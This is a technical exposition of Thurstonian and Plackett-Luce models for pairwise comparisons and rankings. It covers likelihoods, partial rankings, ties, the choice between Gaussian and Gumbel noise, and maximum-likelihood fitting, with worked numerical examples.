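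Treating shared noise as independent can lead to false conclusions. Benavoli and Azzimonti simulated a person's preferences among sixteen room temperatures. They gave each temperature a single noisy utility and derived 80 pairwise preferences from these utilities. A model that assumed independent noise for every preference fitted the noise as though it were part of the utility. Its estimated curve was wrong, and its stated uncertainty was too small. The 80 preferences all depend on the same sixteen draws, so they contain less information than 80 independent ones.

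Real questionnaires often fall between the two extremes. When many people each answer several pairwise questions, the settled differences between them stay the same across questions. Suppose three options have equal average utility and, as in the earlier group example, settled differences make up 0.64 of a total variance of 1. About 9% of people would then give a cycle, compared with 25% if all the noise were fresh and none if it were all settled. The share of cycles therefore roughly indicates how much of the noise persists. For such data, neither the simple product over pairs nor the ranking formula is exactly right, and the model needs a separate term for each person.

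### The likelihood of a set of rankings

Multiplication is correct across rankings if each one has its own independent noise. For n rankings, the likelihood is

L(u) = P(ranking 1 | u) × P(ranking 2 | u) × … × P(ranking n | u)

where u stands for all the utilities together. The product quickly becomes tiny, so researchers take its logarithm, which turns it into a sum and reaches its maximum at the same utilities. If several people give the same order, its log-probability simply counts several times. Marden writes the log-likelihood as a sum over the possible orders, with each order's log-probability multiplied by the number of people who gave it.

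Suppose ten people rank A, B and C, and that four answer ABC, two ACB, two BAC, one BCA and one CAB. At the true utilities, the log-likelihood is

4 · ln 0.337 + 2 · ln 0.212 + 2 · ln 0.212 + ln 0.089 + ln 0.089 = −15.39

This corresponds to a likelihood of about one in five million. Any particular list of ten rankings is improbable, so a likelihood this small doesn't indicate a bad fit. The quality of the fit depends on how this likelihood compares with the likelihood under other utilities.

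| Utilities of A, B and C | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | −17.92 |
| 1, 0.5, 0 | −15.39 |
| 1.29, 0.64, 0 | −15.26 |
| 2, 1, 0 | −16.00 |

The third row is the maximum likelihood estimate. A beats B in seven of the ten rankings, the same result as in the ten separate comparisons that gave an estimated gap of 0.74. The estimate is now 0.64 because it also depends on the other results. B also beats C seven times, so two gaps of 0.74 would put A 1.48 above C. But A beats C only eight times, which alone would suggest a gap of just 1.19.

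The mistaken likelihood causes a larger error for ten rankings than for one. Under the correct likelihood, the ten rankings are about 13 times as probable with the true utilities as with equal utilities. Multiplying all three pairwise probabilities for each ranking gives a factor of about 29. This overstates the evidence because it treats ten rankings as thirty independent answers. Some methods deliberately use the pairs as an approximation, and must then correct for this when they report uncertainty.

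### Integrating out the noise

Benavoli and Azzimonti write the ranking likelihood differently, conditioning on the noise as well as the utilities. If both are known, each ranking has probability 1 or 0. They express this with indicator functions, which equal 1 when a condition holds and 0 otherwise. A ranking of k options has k − 1 indicators, one for the inequality between each pair of adjacent options, and their product is 1 only if every inequality holds.

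With the noise from the first example of a noisy judgement (−0.3, +0.6 and −0.4), the product of indicators is 1 for BAC and 0 for the other five orders. Other noise values can give 1 for a different order. Since we don't observe the noise, we integrate it out by weighting the product for each combination of noise values by that combination's Gaussian density and adding up the results. The sum is the share of noise draws that produce the observed order. The product is 0 whenever an inequality fails, so the integral reduces to the nested one given earlier. A computer can approximate the integral for ABC by drawing many sets of three noise values and counting how often they produce that order, which should be about 337 times in every thousand.

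Each noise term needs an index for the ranking as well as for the option, so that A's noise in the first ranking is a different variable from A's noise in the second. In Benavoli and Azzimonti's main example, a person ranks three desserts on different days of the year, and the noise is indexed by dessert and day. They note that the data may contain contradictory orders for the same day. If two such orders shared the same noise, one would require brownie to have a higher noisy utility than fruit cake and the other the reverse. No noise values satisfy both, so the likelihood would be zero whatever the utilities. With separate noise for each ranking, each ranking has its own integral, and the likelihood is the product of these integrals, as before.

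### Partial rankings

A partial ranking keeps only some of the inequalities of a full ranking. Marden's rule is to add up the probabilities of all the full rankings that agree with it. Integrating over the region where the inequalities implied by the partial ranking hold gives the same probability.

| Report | Inequalities kept | Full orders included | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B, then C | A > B, B > C | ABC | 0.337 |
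| A is best | A > B, A > C | ABC, ACB | 0.549 |
| C is worst | A > C, B > C | ABC, BAC | 0.549 |
| A over C, with B not on offer | A > C | ABC, ACB, BAC | 0.760 |

When a person sees and ranks only some of the options, the likelihood includes the inequalities between adjacent options in their ranking and leaves out the options they didn't see. Marden cites a study of eight soft drinks in which people ranked two groups of four. Each group has 24 possible orders, compared with 40,320 for all eight drinks. Each ranking gives three inequalities. If the noise on the two groups is independent, the probability of both rankings is the product of their separate probabilities.

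Choosing the best of k options gives k − 1 inequalities, each requiring the winner's noisy utility minus another option's to be positive. The winner's utility has the same sign in all these differences, so under Case V any two of them have correlation +½.

A top-k list contains more information than a ranking of a subset, because it also ranks the listed candidates above all the others. When a voter names a top three out of ten candidates, Azari Soufiani and colleagues keep the two inequalities that order those three and add seven that a subset ranking would lack, placing the third candidate above each of those left out. This gives nine inequalities, as many as for a complete ranking, although 5,040 complete rankings agree with the list.

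The extra inequalities are justified only if the person considered the options they left out. Someone who lists three favourite films out of a hundred may not have seen most of the others, and counting those as losers would lower the estimated utilities of obscure films just because they are obscure. Restricting the comparison to films the person has seen is safer.

People can also report their preferences by sorting options into groups. Marden describes a question from the General Social Survey in the United States that asked people to choose the three most desirable qualities for a child from a list of thirteen and mark the best of the three. They then did the same for the three least desirable, marking the worst. The answers form five groups, of 1, 2, 7, 2 and 1 qualities. Each quality must have a higher noisy utility than every quality in the next group down, which gives 2 + 14 + 14 +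 2 = 32 inequalities. There are 20,160 possible orders of the thirteen qualities that satisfy all of them.

Adding up the probabilities of the compatible orders requires an assumption about why the ranking is incomplete. Marden requires the pattern of missing information to be independent of the person's full ranking and not to depend on the utilities. This holds automatically when the researcher decides what to ask, but it may fail when people decide how much to report. In the 1980 election for president of the American Psychological Association, 5,738 voters ranked all five candidates, 2,108 gave a top three, 2,462 a top two and 5,141 only a first choice. Marden reports that a statistical test rejects the assumption for these votes. Voters who gave only a first choice had different preferences from those who ranked more candidates, so fitting a single set of utilities to all the ballots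 could be misleading. Estimating the utilities separately for short and complete ballots would show how much the difference matters.

### Ties

With continuous noise, two noisy utilities are never exactly equal, so the model gives every tie a probability of zero. But people do report ties, and there are two ways to include them in the model.

One way to handle ties is to assume that the person had an order but did not report it. A ranking with A first and B and C tied then has the combined probability of ABC and ACB, 0.549, the same as if the person had only said that A was best. This makes sense when a form limits how many ranks people can use, or when they group options to save time. Under this assumption, the tie gives no information about how close B and C are. Adding up the orders can also be slow. The statistical package Stata accepts tied ranks in its probit command for rankings, but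 according to its manual, computing time increases with the number of ties.

The alternative is to treat a tie as evidence that the options felt nearly equal. *Tractable Ridge Regression for Paired Comparisons* (2024) adds a threshold, which we can call g. Option 1 wins if its noisy utility is at least g higher, option 2 wins if its own is more than g higher, and anything in between is a tie. Under Case V the three probabilities are

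P(1 wins) = Φ((u₁ − u₂ − g) / (√2 · s))

P(2 wins) = Φ((u₂ − u₁ − g) / (√2 · s))

P(tie) = 1 − P(1 wins) − P(2 wins)

With a threshold of 0.3 in the running example, A beats B with probability 0.556, B beats A with probability 0.286, and they tie with probability 0.158. Setting the threshold to zero removes the ties and returns the probability that A beats B to 0.638. Researchers estimate the threshold along with the utilities, and a larger share of ties leads to a larger estimate. The same paper allows for an order effect by adding a constant to the difference in favour of the option with the advantage of position, such as the home team in a match.

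With a threshold of 0.3, the ranking ABC requires A to lead B and B to lead C by more than 0.3 each, which lowers its probability from 0.337 to 0.228. A's lead over C still follows from these two conditions. If A and B tie and both rank above C, comparing only neighbours is no longer enough, and the likelihood must include all three pairwise conditions: A and B lie within 0.3 of each other, A leads C by more than 0.3, and B leads C by more than 0.3.

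This is because near-equality does not carry over from pair to pair. Suppose the noisy utilities of A, B and C are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. A ties with B, and B ties with C, but A beats C by 0.4. Benavoli and Azzimonti make the same point about a threshold on the utilities themselves, using the example of two temperatures that are each indistinguishable from a third but noticeably different from each other. A ranking with ties cannot record this pattern, since it must either tie all three options or separate B from A or C. When ties are common and the researcher wants to know how close the options are, asking about each pair separately avoids forcing that choice, provided the likelihood then treats the noise as drawn afresh for each question.

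## Choosing between Gaussian and Gumbel noise

In 1927 Thurstone wanted someone to check whether the normal distribution gave smaller errors than triangular or other distributions, and thought such a demonstration might be the most fundamental discovery yet made in psychological measurement. The *Gumbel distribution*, also called the double exponential, became the popular alternative. Under Gumbel noise the probability of a ranking has a short formula, whereas Gaussian noise requires an integral.

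### The Bradley-Terry and Plackett-Luce formulas

A standard Gumbel draw is at or below x with probability exp(−e^(−x)). The distribution has one peak and a long right tail, so unusually high draws are much more common than unusually low ones. About 4.2% of draws lie more than two standard deviations above the mean, and fewer than 0.1% lie that far below it. For Gaussian noise, both figures are 2.3%.

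Subtracting one Gumbel draw from another cancels the skew. The difference follows the logistic distribution, a symmetric bell curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal. The probability that option 1 beats option 2 is then

P(1 beats 2) = e^u₁ / (e^u₁ + e^u₂)

This is the *Bradley-Terry model*. For a ranking of three options, Gumbel noise gives

P(ABC) = e^uA / (e^uA + e^uB + e^uC) × e^uB / (e^uB + e^uC)

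This is the *Plackett-Luce model*. It describes a person who ranks options by picking a favourite, then a favourite from the rest, and so on, choosing each option with probability proportional to its *strength*, e^u. It is also called the exploded logit (Benavoli and Azzimonti).

The formula is simple because Gumbel noise lets a ranking be treated as a series of separate choices. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* sets out the first step for a single choice. Raising e to minus each noisy utility gives independent exponential waiting times, and the option with the highest noisy utility has the shortest wait. Exponential waiting times are memoryless, so once A's wait ends, the remaining waits for B and C have the same distributions as at the start, and second place is a fresh choice between the two. Gaussian noise lacks this property, and Evans and colleagues show that even the probability of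 coming first among three options is complicated.

The unit of utility is arbitrary here too, as it was for Gaussian noise. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) makes the unit explicit by writing the strength as e^(βu), where a larger β means less noise. In the running example, setting β = 1.135 makes A beat B with probability 0.638, as in the Gaussian model, and determines the other probabilities.

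| Event | Gaussian noise | Gumbel noise |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.638 | 0.638 |
| A over C | 0.760 | 0.757 |
| ABC | 0.337 | 0.338 |
| ACB | 0.212 | 0.192 |
| BAC | 0.212 | 0.227 |
| BCA | 0.089 | 0.073 |
| CAB | 0.089 | 0.109 |
| CBA | 0.061 | 0.062 |

The two models predict nearly the same pairwise probabilities. Even if the probability for A over B were known exactly, it would take more than 100,000 comparisons of A with C to tell 0.757 from 0.760 reliably. Their predictions differ more when one option is far better than the other. With a utility gap of 3, the weaker option wins 1.7% of the time under Gaussian noise and 3.2% under Gumbel noise. A surprising win is therefore stronger evidence against a large gap in the Gaussian model, so a careless click on the wrong option will distort that model's estimates more.

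### Luce's choice axiom and Yellott's theorem

The psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived the same formulas in 1959 from an assumption about observable choices, without mentioning noise. His assumption, now called *Luce's choice axiom*, is that the odds of choosing one option over another stay the same whatever else is on offer. If a person picks tea over coffee at odds of two to one, the odds stay two to one when the menu also includes milk. The axiom implies that every option has a strength and that people choose each option with probability proportional to its strength. The survey *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) treats the axiom as the defining property of the Plackett-Luce model.

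Luce published a table showing that his choice axiom and Thurstone's Case V give almost identical predictions for pairs. Ernest Adams and Samuel Messick had already proved that a model with independent noise matches the axiom for pairs exactly when the differences in noise are logistic. Eric Holman and A. A. J. Marley later showed that Gumbel noise matches it for choices from any number of options, but nobody knew whether any other noise distribution did too.

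Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, considered noise that is independent and has the same shape for every option. The paper showed that Gumbel noise is the only such noise that satisfies Luce's axiom when people choose among three options as well as between pairs. If people choose only between pairs, other distributions also satisfy the axiom because their differences are logistic too, although the expression defining the known example fills at least a page.

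If the differences between independent noise terms are normal, the noise terms themselves must be normal, by a theorem that Harald Cramér proved in 1936. Perfect knowledge of the pairwise probabilities would therefore identify Case V, but not Gumbel noise. The theorem is of little help with real data, because the logistic and normal curves are too similar to tell apart with ordinary samples.

All these results require the noise to be independent across options. A mood that shifts every option's utility equally cancels out when the options are compared, and Yellott points out that this holds whatever distribution the mood has. A researcher who allows correlated noise therefore can't determine the shape of its distribution from any number of choices.

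Yellott (1980) proved in *Generalized Thurstone Models for Ranking* that full rankings need as many options as single choices do to identify the noise distribution, even though four options have 24 possible orders and only four possible winners. If two noise distributions give the same probabilities for choices from every subset of the options, they also give the same probabilities for every ranking. Rankings may still distinguish the distributions with fewer people, because each ranking provides more data than a single choice.

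### Ranking from the top or from the bottom

In the running example, people with Gaussian noise are equally likely to swap the top two options (BAC) or the bottom two (ACB). With Gumbel noise, they are more likely to swap the top two (probability 0.227) than the bottom two (0.192).

Because Gumbel noise has a long upper tail, C sometimes gets a draw high enough to pass both A and B, which gives CAB. A less often gets a draw low enough to fall behind both B and C, which gives BCA. CAB therefore has probability 0.109 and BCA only 0.073. Under either kind of noise, C beats B 36% of the time, in one of the orders CAB, ACB or CBA, so if CAB accounts for more of that 36%, less is left for ACB.

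Suppose the researcher now asks people to name the worst option first, then the worst of the rest, and applies the Plackett-Luce formula to these choices with the signs of the utilities reversed. The long tail of the noise is now on the side of bad impressions. The probability of ACB rises to 0.227 and that of BAC falls to 0.192, although the options and their utilities are the same. Unlike Case V, Plackett-Luce lacks *reversibility*, which requires each order to have the same probability whether people start with the best option or the worst.

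H. D. Block and Jacob Marschak showed in 1960, extending a result of Luce's, that this is unavoidable. They combined three assumptions that each seem harmless:

1. Choices and rankings come from the same noisy utilities. The probability of choosing A from the three options is then the probability of ABC plus that of ACB.
2. A ranking is a series of independent choices. The probability of ABC is the probability of choosing A from all three, times the probability of choosing B over C.
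3. Rankings are reversible.

Together these imply that the person is indifferent between all the options, so that every order of three has probability 1/6.

In the proof, the first two assumptions imply Luce's choice axiom in both directions, so each option has one strength for being picked as best and another for being picked as worst. Reversibility for pairs makes the second strength the inverse of the first. For a ranking of three, reversibility then requires the square of the middle option's strength to equal the product of the other two. In the running example this holds for ABC, because B's utility is exactly halfway between the others, so ABC has probability 0.338 whether the ranking is built from the best option down or from the worst up. But the condition must also hold for ACB, where C is in the middle, and for BAC, where A is, and it holds for all three rankings only if the strengths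 are equal.

Yellott found the theorem puzzling, because the choice axiom seems to have nothing to do with the direction of ranking. In 1980 he explained that picking the smallest noisy utility is the same as flipping every sign and picking the largest. This also flips the noise, so its long tail moves to the other side. Flipped Gumbel noise is no longer Gumbel, so it violates the choice axiom, which by his earlier theorem only Gumbel noise satisfies for three options. Symmetric noise is unchanged by flipping, so it is always reversible. He also found some odd asymmetric distributions that are reversible for, say, three options but not for four.

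Plackett-Luce rankings are not reversible, while Case V rankings cannot be broken into independent successive choices. Under Case V, A comes first with probability 0.549 and B beats C with probability 0.638. If these events were independent, the ranking ABC would have probability 0.350, but its probability is 0.337. B is above C in only 61% of the rankings where A comes first, because B's highest draws tend to put B itself first and are therefore scarce when A wins.

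The choice axiom can also be kept both for choosing the best option and for choosing the worst. Yellott (1977) suggested that a person looking for the worst option might reverse only the utilities and leave the noise unchanged. The noise would then belong to the act of choosing instead of to the person's impression of each option. This is coherent, but it departs from Thurstone's account, in which a person has one impression of each option and uses the same impressions to rank from the best down or from the worst up.

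### How much irreversibility matters

Yellott found by computer search that, with three options, the probability of an order never differs by more than 0.05 between the two directions. He attributed this to the fairly mild skew of the Gumbel curve and concluded that the difference would be practically impossible to detect in an experiment.

That now looks too strong. In the running example, the largest difference is 0.036, and a chi-squared test on the six orders would detect it four times out of five with about 650 rankings in each direction. Some ranking datasets are much larger. A failure of reversibility would not be conclusive evidence for Gumbel noise, though, because people may think differently when they look for faults first.

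The effect on estimated utilities is also modest. The ten rankings used earlier to illustrate the likelihood are perfectly balanced between the top and the bottom, and the Gaussian estimate puts B halfway between A and C. The Plackett-Luce estimate puts A 0.77 above B and B 0.67 above C. Fitting Plackett-Luce to the same rankings from the bottom up swaps the two gaps.

The Gaussian and Plackett-Luce models fit the rankings almost equally well, with log-likelihoods of −15.26 and −15.33, so the fit is no reason to prefer either. With so few rankings, the uneven spacing is much smaller than the sampling error. But more data would not remove the unevenness, so anyone who needs to compare the gap at the top with the gap at the bottom should fit the model with both kinds of noise or use symmetric noise.

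The direction of the ranking can also cause a programming error. Some data rank costs, where lower is better. *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* notes that sorting noisy costs from lowest to highest gives the Plackett-Luce model only if the Gumbel noise is reflected, so that its long tail is on the low side. Adding ordinary Gumbel noise instead gives a different model. Gaussian noise is symmetric, so its sign makes no difference.

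### Near-duplicates

A better-known objection to Plackett-Luce is that it mishandles similar options. Luce's choice axiom is a probabilistic form of *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, the property that the odds between two options do not depend on what else is offered. Suppose a person values a beach holiday and a city break equally, and picks each half the time. If a travel agent adds a second, almost identical beach holiday, Plackett-Luce gives each of the three options a probability of 1/3, so the chance of choosing a beach holiday rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

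Suppose a person is equally likely to prefer a city break or a beach holiday on any given day. If a second, similar beach holiday is added, both beach holidays will appeal to them on the same days, so the probabilities should be about 1/2 for the city break and 1/4 for each beach holiday. Adding the second beach holiday therefore changes the odds between the city break and the first beach holiday from 1:1 to 2:1, which independence of irrelevant alternatives rules out.

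Switching to Case V with independent noise does not help, because the three options have equal utilities and equal noise, so by symmetry each still gets 1/3. Case V generally violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, but only slightly and for reasons unrelated to similarity. In the running example, the odds of A against B are 1.76 when people compare just those two and 1.82 when C is also available, regardless of how similar C is to either.

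Correlated noise removes the problem completely. If both beach holidays have the same noise, they rise and fall together, and the city break wins half the time. For partial correlation r between the beach holidays, with the city break's noise independent of both, the city break wins with probability

1/4 + arcsin((1 + r)/2)/2π

| Correlation between the beach holidays | City break chosen | Each beach holiday chosen |
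|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 0.5 | 0.385 | 0.308 |
| 0.8 | 0.428 | 0.286 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.250 |

The correlation must be higher between the similar options than between the others, because a mood that shifts all three utilities equally doesn't change their ranking. A choice model with jointly normal utilities and a full covariance matrix is usually called the multinomial probit, the name used in *Active Ranking with Subset-wise Preferences* (2018). Its covariances are the reason to use Gaussian noise when some options are alike, so setting them all to zero loses that advantage.

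Yellott argued for Gumbel noise by duplicating the options. He imagined a person choosing one drink from a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk, and then choosing again from the same number of identical copies of each. It seems reasonable that the chance of choosing coffee should not change. He proved that, among models with independent noise of the same shape for every option, only Gumbel noise guarantees this.

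The proof uses the distribution of the largest of several noise draws. The largest of ten Gumbel draws has the same spread as a single draw but is shifted upwards, by the same amount for coffee, tea and milk. The largest of ten Gaussian draws varies less than a single draw, so the same gap in utility has a larger effect on the choice. With independent Gaussian noise, if coffee beats tea 64% of the time when there is one cup of each, it wins about 67% of the time with two cups of each and 73% with ten.

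But the argument assumes that each identical cup gets its own noise. Someone who wants coffee presumably likes every cup of it equally. If the copies share one draw, adding more cups of each drink doesn't change the probability of choosing coffee, and every noise distribution passes the test. The theorem supports Gumbel noise when people judge the items separately, for example when a shop stocks equal numbers of different novels in each genre. It gives little reason to prefer Gumbel noise for true duplicates, and adding copies of only one drink causes the same problem as the beach holidays.

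### Evidence from choices and rankings

Researchers have mostly been unable to distinguish Gaussian from Gumbel noise using pairwise choices. In 1969 Richard Dawkins reported many such choices to support his own threshold model. Yellott notes that Dawkins's model, the choice axiom and Case V all fit those data very well, because their predictions are nearly identical.

*Theoretical and empirical comparison of Luce's choice model and logistic Thurstone model* (Kornbrot, 1978) tested related models on judgements of loudness. Two undergraduates listened to eight tones, half a decibel apart, and pressed a key from 1 to 8 to say which they had heard. Each gave at least 2,000 answers in each of two conditions. In one, they lost the same number of points for overestimates and underestimates. In the other, they lost nine points for an overestimate and one for an underestimate, which encouraged them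 to answer low.

A chi-squared statistic measured how far each model's predictions were from the answers. In the second condition a good model should have scored about 23 for one listener and 20 for the other.

| Model | First listener | Second listener |
|---|---|---|
| Luce's choice model | 289.0 | 245.5 |
| Thurstone model, logistic differences | 21.9 | 19.6 |
| Thurstone model, normal differences | 32.1 | 15.5 |

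The model that failed was Luce's model for sorting stimuli into categories, which is different from Plackett-Luce. It multiplies the similarity between tones by a bias towards each answer, and has no built-in order from soft to loud. In the Thurstone models, the listener compares a noisy loudness with noisy boundaries between the categories. Gumbel noise in both would make their differences logistic, and the logistic version fitted well. Kornbrot concluded that neither the normal nor the logistic version was clearly better. The experiment had two listeners and no rankings, so it does not favour either kind of noise for ranked preferences.

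Studies of rankings seem at first to favour Gaussian noise more clearly. Azari Soufiani and colleagues fitted a Gaussian model and Plackett-Luce to small random samples from 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi and from 280 votes in an election with fifteen candidates. They then checked how well each model predicted 100 other votes from the same dataset. With samples of 50, the Gaussian model's log-likelihood on those votes was higher by 40.1 for sushi and 87.4 for the election. On average, each vote was about 1.5 times as probable under the Gaussian model for sushi and 2.4 times for the election. Both differences were statistically significant. With samples of 10, no difference was significant, and Plackett-Luce predicted the sushi rankings better on average.

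However, their Gaussian model gave each option its own variance, unlike Case V and Plackett-Luce, so the comparison changes both the shape of the noise and whether the variances can differ. On the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises extra parameters heavily, the Gaussian model's lead was not significant for either dataset, even with samples of 50.

Mao, Azari Soufiani and colleagues (2013), in *Capturing Variation and Uncertainty in Human Judgment*, used all 5,000 sushi rankings. For each pair of kinds, they compared the share of people who ranked one above the other with the share each model predicted. The Gaussian model with free variances came much closer to the actual shares than Plackett-Luce. Sea urchin, which people tend to love or hate, had the largest variance, and the tuna roll had the smallest.

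They attribute the better fit to the variances. In Plackett-Luce, an option's chance of winning must rise steadily as its opponents get worse, and the sushi data did not follow that pattern. Case V has the same constraint, because its pairwise probabilities also depend only on the gap in utility. It would have failed here too, so the sushi result supports unequal variances but is almost no evidence about whether the noise is Gaussian or Gumbel.

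The same researchers analysed two tasks with correct answers. People ranked four sliding-tile puzzles by how few moves each was from its solution, or four pictures by the number of dots in them, and each task produced 3,200 rankings. The Gaussian model again matched the pairwise shares best. The estimated variances were closer to equal than for sushi, so these data are better for comparing the two noise shapes. Mao and colleagues did not report a version with fixed variances, so that comparison remains to be done.

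Simulations can compare Gaussian and Gumbel noise while holding everything else constant. *Optimal Selection Using Algorithmic Rankings with Side Information* (2025) derives its theory for Gumbel noise, then repeats the calculations with Gaussian noise in a setting with one high-value item among several ordinary ones. The probability of finding that item at each position in the ranking followed very similar patterns under both distributions.

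Dependence between the noise terms matters much more. *Generalized Engression Models* (2026) simulates rankings of four items and compares Plackett-Luce with a more flexible regression method. When the noise was independent and Gumbel, Plackett-Luce did better with 500 rankings, even though it used the wrong formula for the utilities. It fell behind on every measure only with 10,000 rankings. When the noise terms were dependent, which violates Plackett-Luce's assumption of independence, its predictions were far from the truth at every sample size.

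### When each choice is reasonable

For pairwise comparisons with moderate gaps, either model works, though Bradley-Terry is usually more convenient. Its utilities are on a different scale. Multiplying a Case V gap of up to about 1 by roughly 1.13 to 1.15 gives the Bradley-Terry gap with the same probability. The choice matters more when many comparisons are very one-sided. The logistic curve is then safer if people sometimes click the wrong option, because its tails are heavier.

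For rankings, Plackett-Luce is a sensible default if the options are distinct, people disagree about each option to a similar degree, and they rank from the top by picking a favourite and then the best of what remains. It also takes much less computation when the lists are long. Case V is better if the direction of ranking was arbitrary, or if the researcher wants the estimates to treat both ends of the list alike.

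The case for Gaussian noise is much stronger when the model allows variances or correlations to differ between items. Unequal variances are useful for a set of ten kinds of sushi that includes sea urchin, since opinions of it may vary more than opinions of the others. Correlations are useful for a list of holidays that includes several similar beaches. A researcher who has neither the data to estimate these variances and correlations nor a reason to fix them in advance gains little by replacing Plackett-Luce with Case V.

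## Fitting utilities to observed rankings

Thurstone fitted his utilities by hand from a table of proportions, and the method still works for pairs. Suppose a large group compares the options of the running example, and 64% prefer A to B, 76% prefer A to C and 64% prefer B to C. Three steps recover the utilities:

1. Convert each proportion to a *normal deviate*, the point at which the normal cumulative distribution function equals that proportion. A proportion of 0.64 gives 0.358, and 0.76 gives 0.706.
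2. Multiply each deviate by 1.414 to get the utility gap in units of one option's noise.
3. For each option, average its gaps over all the options, counting its gap to itself as zero.

| | Gap to A | Gap to B | Gap to C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.51 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| B | −0.51 | 0 | 0.51 | 0.00 |
| C | −1.00 | −0.51 | 0 | −0.50 |

The averages are the true utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0, shifted so that they sum to zero.

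The averaging is necessary because observed gaps rarely add up exactly. Tsukida and Gupta (2011), in *How to Analyze Paired Comparison Data*, credit the statistician Frederick Mosteller with showing that Thurstone's averages are a least-squares solution, meaning that they minimise the sum of squared differences between the observed and fitted gaps. For the ten rankings used earlier, averaging puts A 0.64 above B and B 0.64 above C, which agrees to two decimals with the maximum likelihood estimate from the full rankings.

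The method gives every pair the same weight, although some deviates are much less certain than others. With 100 comparisons per pair, a deviate has a standard error of about 0.13 if one item wins 50% of them and 0.37 if it wins 99%. The simple averages also require data on every pair. They work best for a small, complete table without lopsided results.

### Unanimous answers

If all ten people prefer A to C, the proportion is 1 and its normal deviate is infinite, so the averages are infinite too. Leaving the pair out avoids this, but Tsukida and Gupta object that it discards evidence of a strong preference. Changing the count slightly also avoids it, but recording 9.5 wins out of ten gives a gap of 2.33, while nine gives 1.81, and the data provide no basis for choosing between them.

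Maximum likelihood needs no such adjustment here. For separate pairwise comparisons under Case V, the log-likelihood is

ln L(u) = Σ Cᵢⱼ · ln Φ((uᵢ − uⱼ)/√2)

where Cᵢⱼ is the number of times option i beat option j, and the sum runs over all ordered pairs. A count of zero simply adds nothing. Suppose A beats C ten times out of ten, while A beats B and B beats C seven times each. The estimate then puts A 2.16 above C. A larger gap would fit the unanimous pair better but would make B's three wins over A and C's three wins over B too improbable.

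Tsukida and Gupta conclude that maximum likelihood avoids the problem of unanimous pairs, but this is true only if other comparisons limit the gap between the two utilities. If A wins every comparison with B and C, raising A's utility always increases the likelihood, so the estimate is still infinite.

A *prior*, a probability distribution for the utilities before seeing the data, keeps the estimate finite. Tsukida and Gupta suggest independent standard normal priors when little is known. This subtracts half the sum of the squared utilities from the log-likelihood, which penalises very large utilities. In the units of the running example, the estimated gap between two options is then 2.07 if one wins ten comparisons out of ten, and 3.36 if it wins 100 out of 100. The prior also shrinks estimates that were already finite, so the gap of 0.74 from seven wins out of ten becomes 0.63.

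These figures are the most probable gaps given the data and the prior. Tsukida and Gupta also describe averaging the gap over all possible values, weighted by probability. They expect this to be more accurate on average because it uses the whole likelihood, not only its peak.

### When the likelihood has a single peak

A program that maximises a likelihood usually starts from a guess and moves uphill, so it could stop at a minor peak and miss the highest one. Azari Soufiani and colleagues proved that this can't happen for rankings if the noise has a *log-concave* density of fixed shape, with only the means unknown. The log-likelihood is then *concave* in the means, so any peak is a global maximum.

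A density is log-concave if its logarithm never curves upwards. The normal density is log-concave because its logarithm is a downward parabola, and the Gumbel density is log-concave too. Options may have different variances, as long as the researcher fixes them in advance.

The proof treats a ranking as a set of linear inequalities in the utilities and the noise, such as A's utility plus its noise exceeding B's utility plus its noise. A theorem of András Prékopa shows that the probability that log-concave noise satisfies such inequalities is a log-concave function of the utilities. Each ranking therefore adds a concave term to the log-likelihood, which is concave because it is the sum of these terms.

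Halfway between two points, a concave function is at least as high as the average of its values at those points. The log-likelihood of the ten rankings is −17.92 at utilities 0, 0, 0 and −16.00 at utilities 2, 1, 0, and the average of these two values is −16.96. At the halfway point, 1, 0.5, 0, the log-likelihood is −15.39, which is above the average and so consistent with concavity.

The theorem does not cover Cauchy noise, although Azari Soufiani and colleagues also mistakenly list it among the cases that qualify. The Cauchy distribution has such heavy tails that the logarithm of its density curves upwards beyond one scale unit from the centre. A program that fits Cauchy noise could therefore stop at a peak of the likelihood that is not the highest.

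The guarantee also fails when the variances are unknown. Suppose A is one unit above B and a person prefers A. The log-probability of that answer is −0.173 if the noise on the difference has a standard deviation of 1, and −0.461 if it is 3. At a standard deviation of 2, the log-probability is −0.369, which is below the average of those two values, −0.317, so the log-likelihood isn't concave. Anyone who estimates variances should run the program from several starting points, including the equal-variance solution, and compare the final log-likelihoods.

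### When the maximum is finite

Concavity doesn't guarantee that the likelihood has a maximum. If A wins every comparison, for example, the likelihood keeps rising as A's utility increases. Azari Soufiani and colleagues show that, with one utility fixed at zero, the likelihood of a set of rankings reaches its maximum at finite utilities if and only if, for every split of the options into two groups, each group has a member that some ranking places above a member of the other.

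To see why the condition is necessary, suppose eight people rank three options ABC and two rank them ACB. Neither B nor C ranks above A, so raising A's utility always makes the data more probable. The estimated gap between B and C stays finite because C sometimes beats B. As A's utility grows, this gap approaches 1.19, the value for eight wins out of ten.

The condition is also sufficient. If B ranks above A even once, A's fitted utility cannot exceed B's by too much, because a very large lead would make that ranking almost impossible and the likelihood would fall below its value at equal utilities. When the condition holds, a chain of such limits connects every option to every other, so the fitted utilities stay finite.

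Small studies usually meet the condition, but studies with many options and few comparisons may not. *Moment estimation in paired comparison models with a growing number of subjects* simulated data in which random pairs of options were compared once. With 100 options, the condition failed in every dataset when each option was compared with about five others, in 26% of datasets when it was compared with about 13, and in 0.5% when it was compared with about 21. With 1,000 options, it failed in every dataset even when each option was compared with about seven others, because among so many options a few will win or lose all their comparisons by chance.

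A researcher can check the condition before fitting by drawing an arrow from each option to every option it has beaten at least once, then testing whether a path of arrows leads from every option to every other. If not, the researcher can collect more comparisons, add a prior, or estimate utilities separately within each group of options where such paths do exist.

### Why rankings need numerical methods

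For pairs, each term of the likelihood is a value of Φ, which statistics packages compute quickly. A ranking of three or more options requires the nested integral given earlier. For ABC, the innermost integral is Φ(1 − b), where b is B's noisy utility. The next integral, of φ(b − 0.5) · Φ(1 − b) over the values of b above C's noisy utility, has no elementary formula. Each further option adds another integral.

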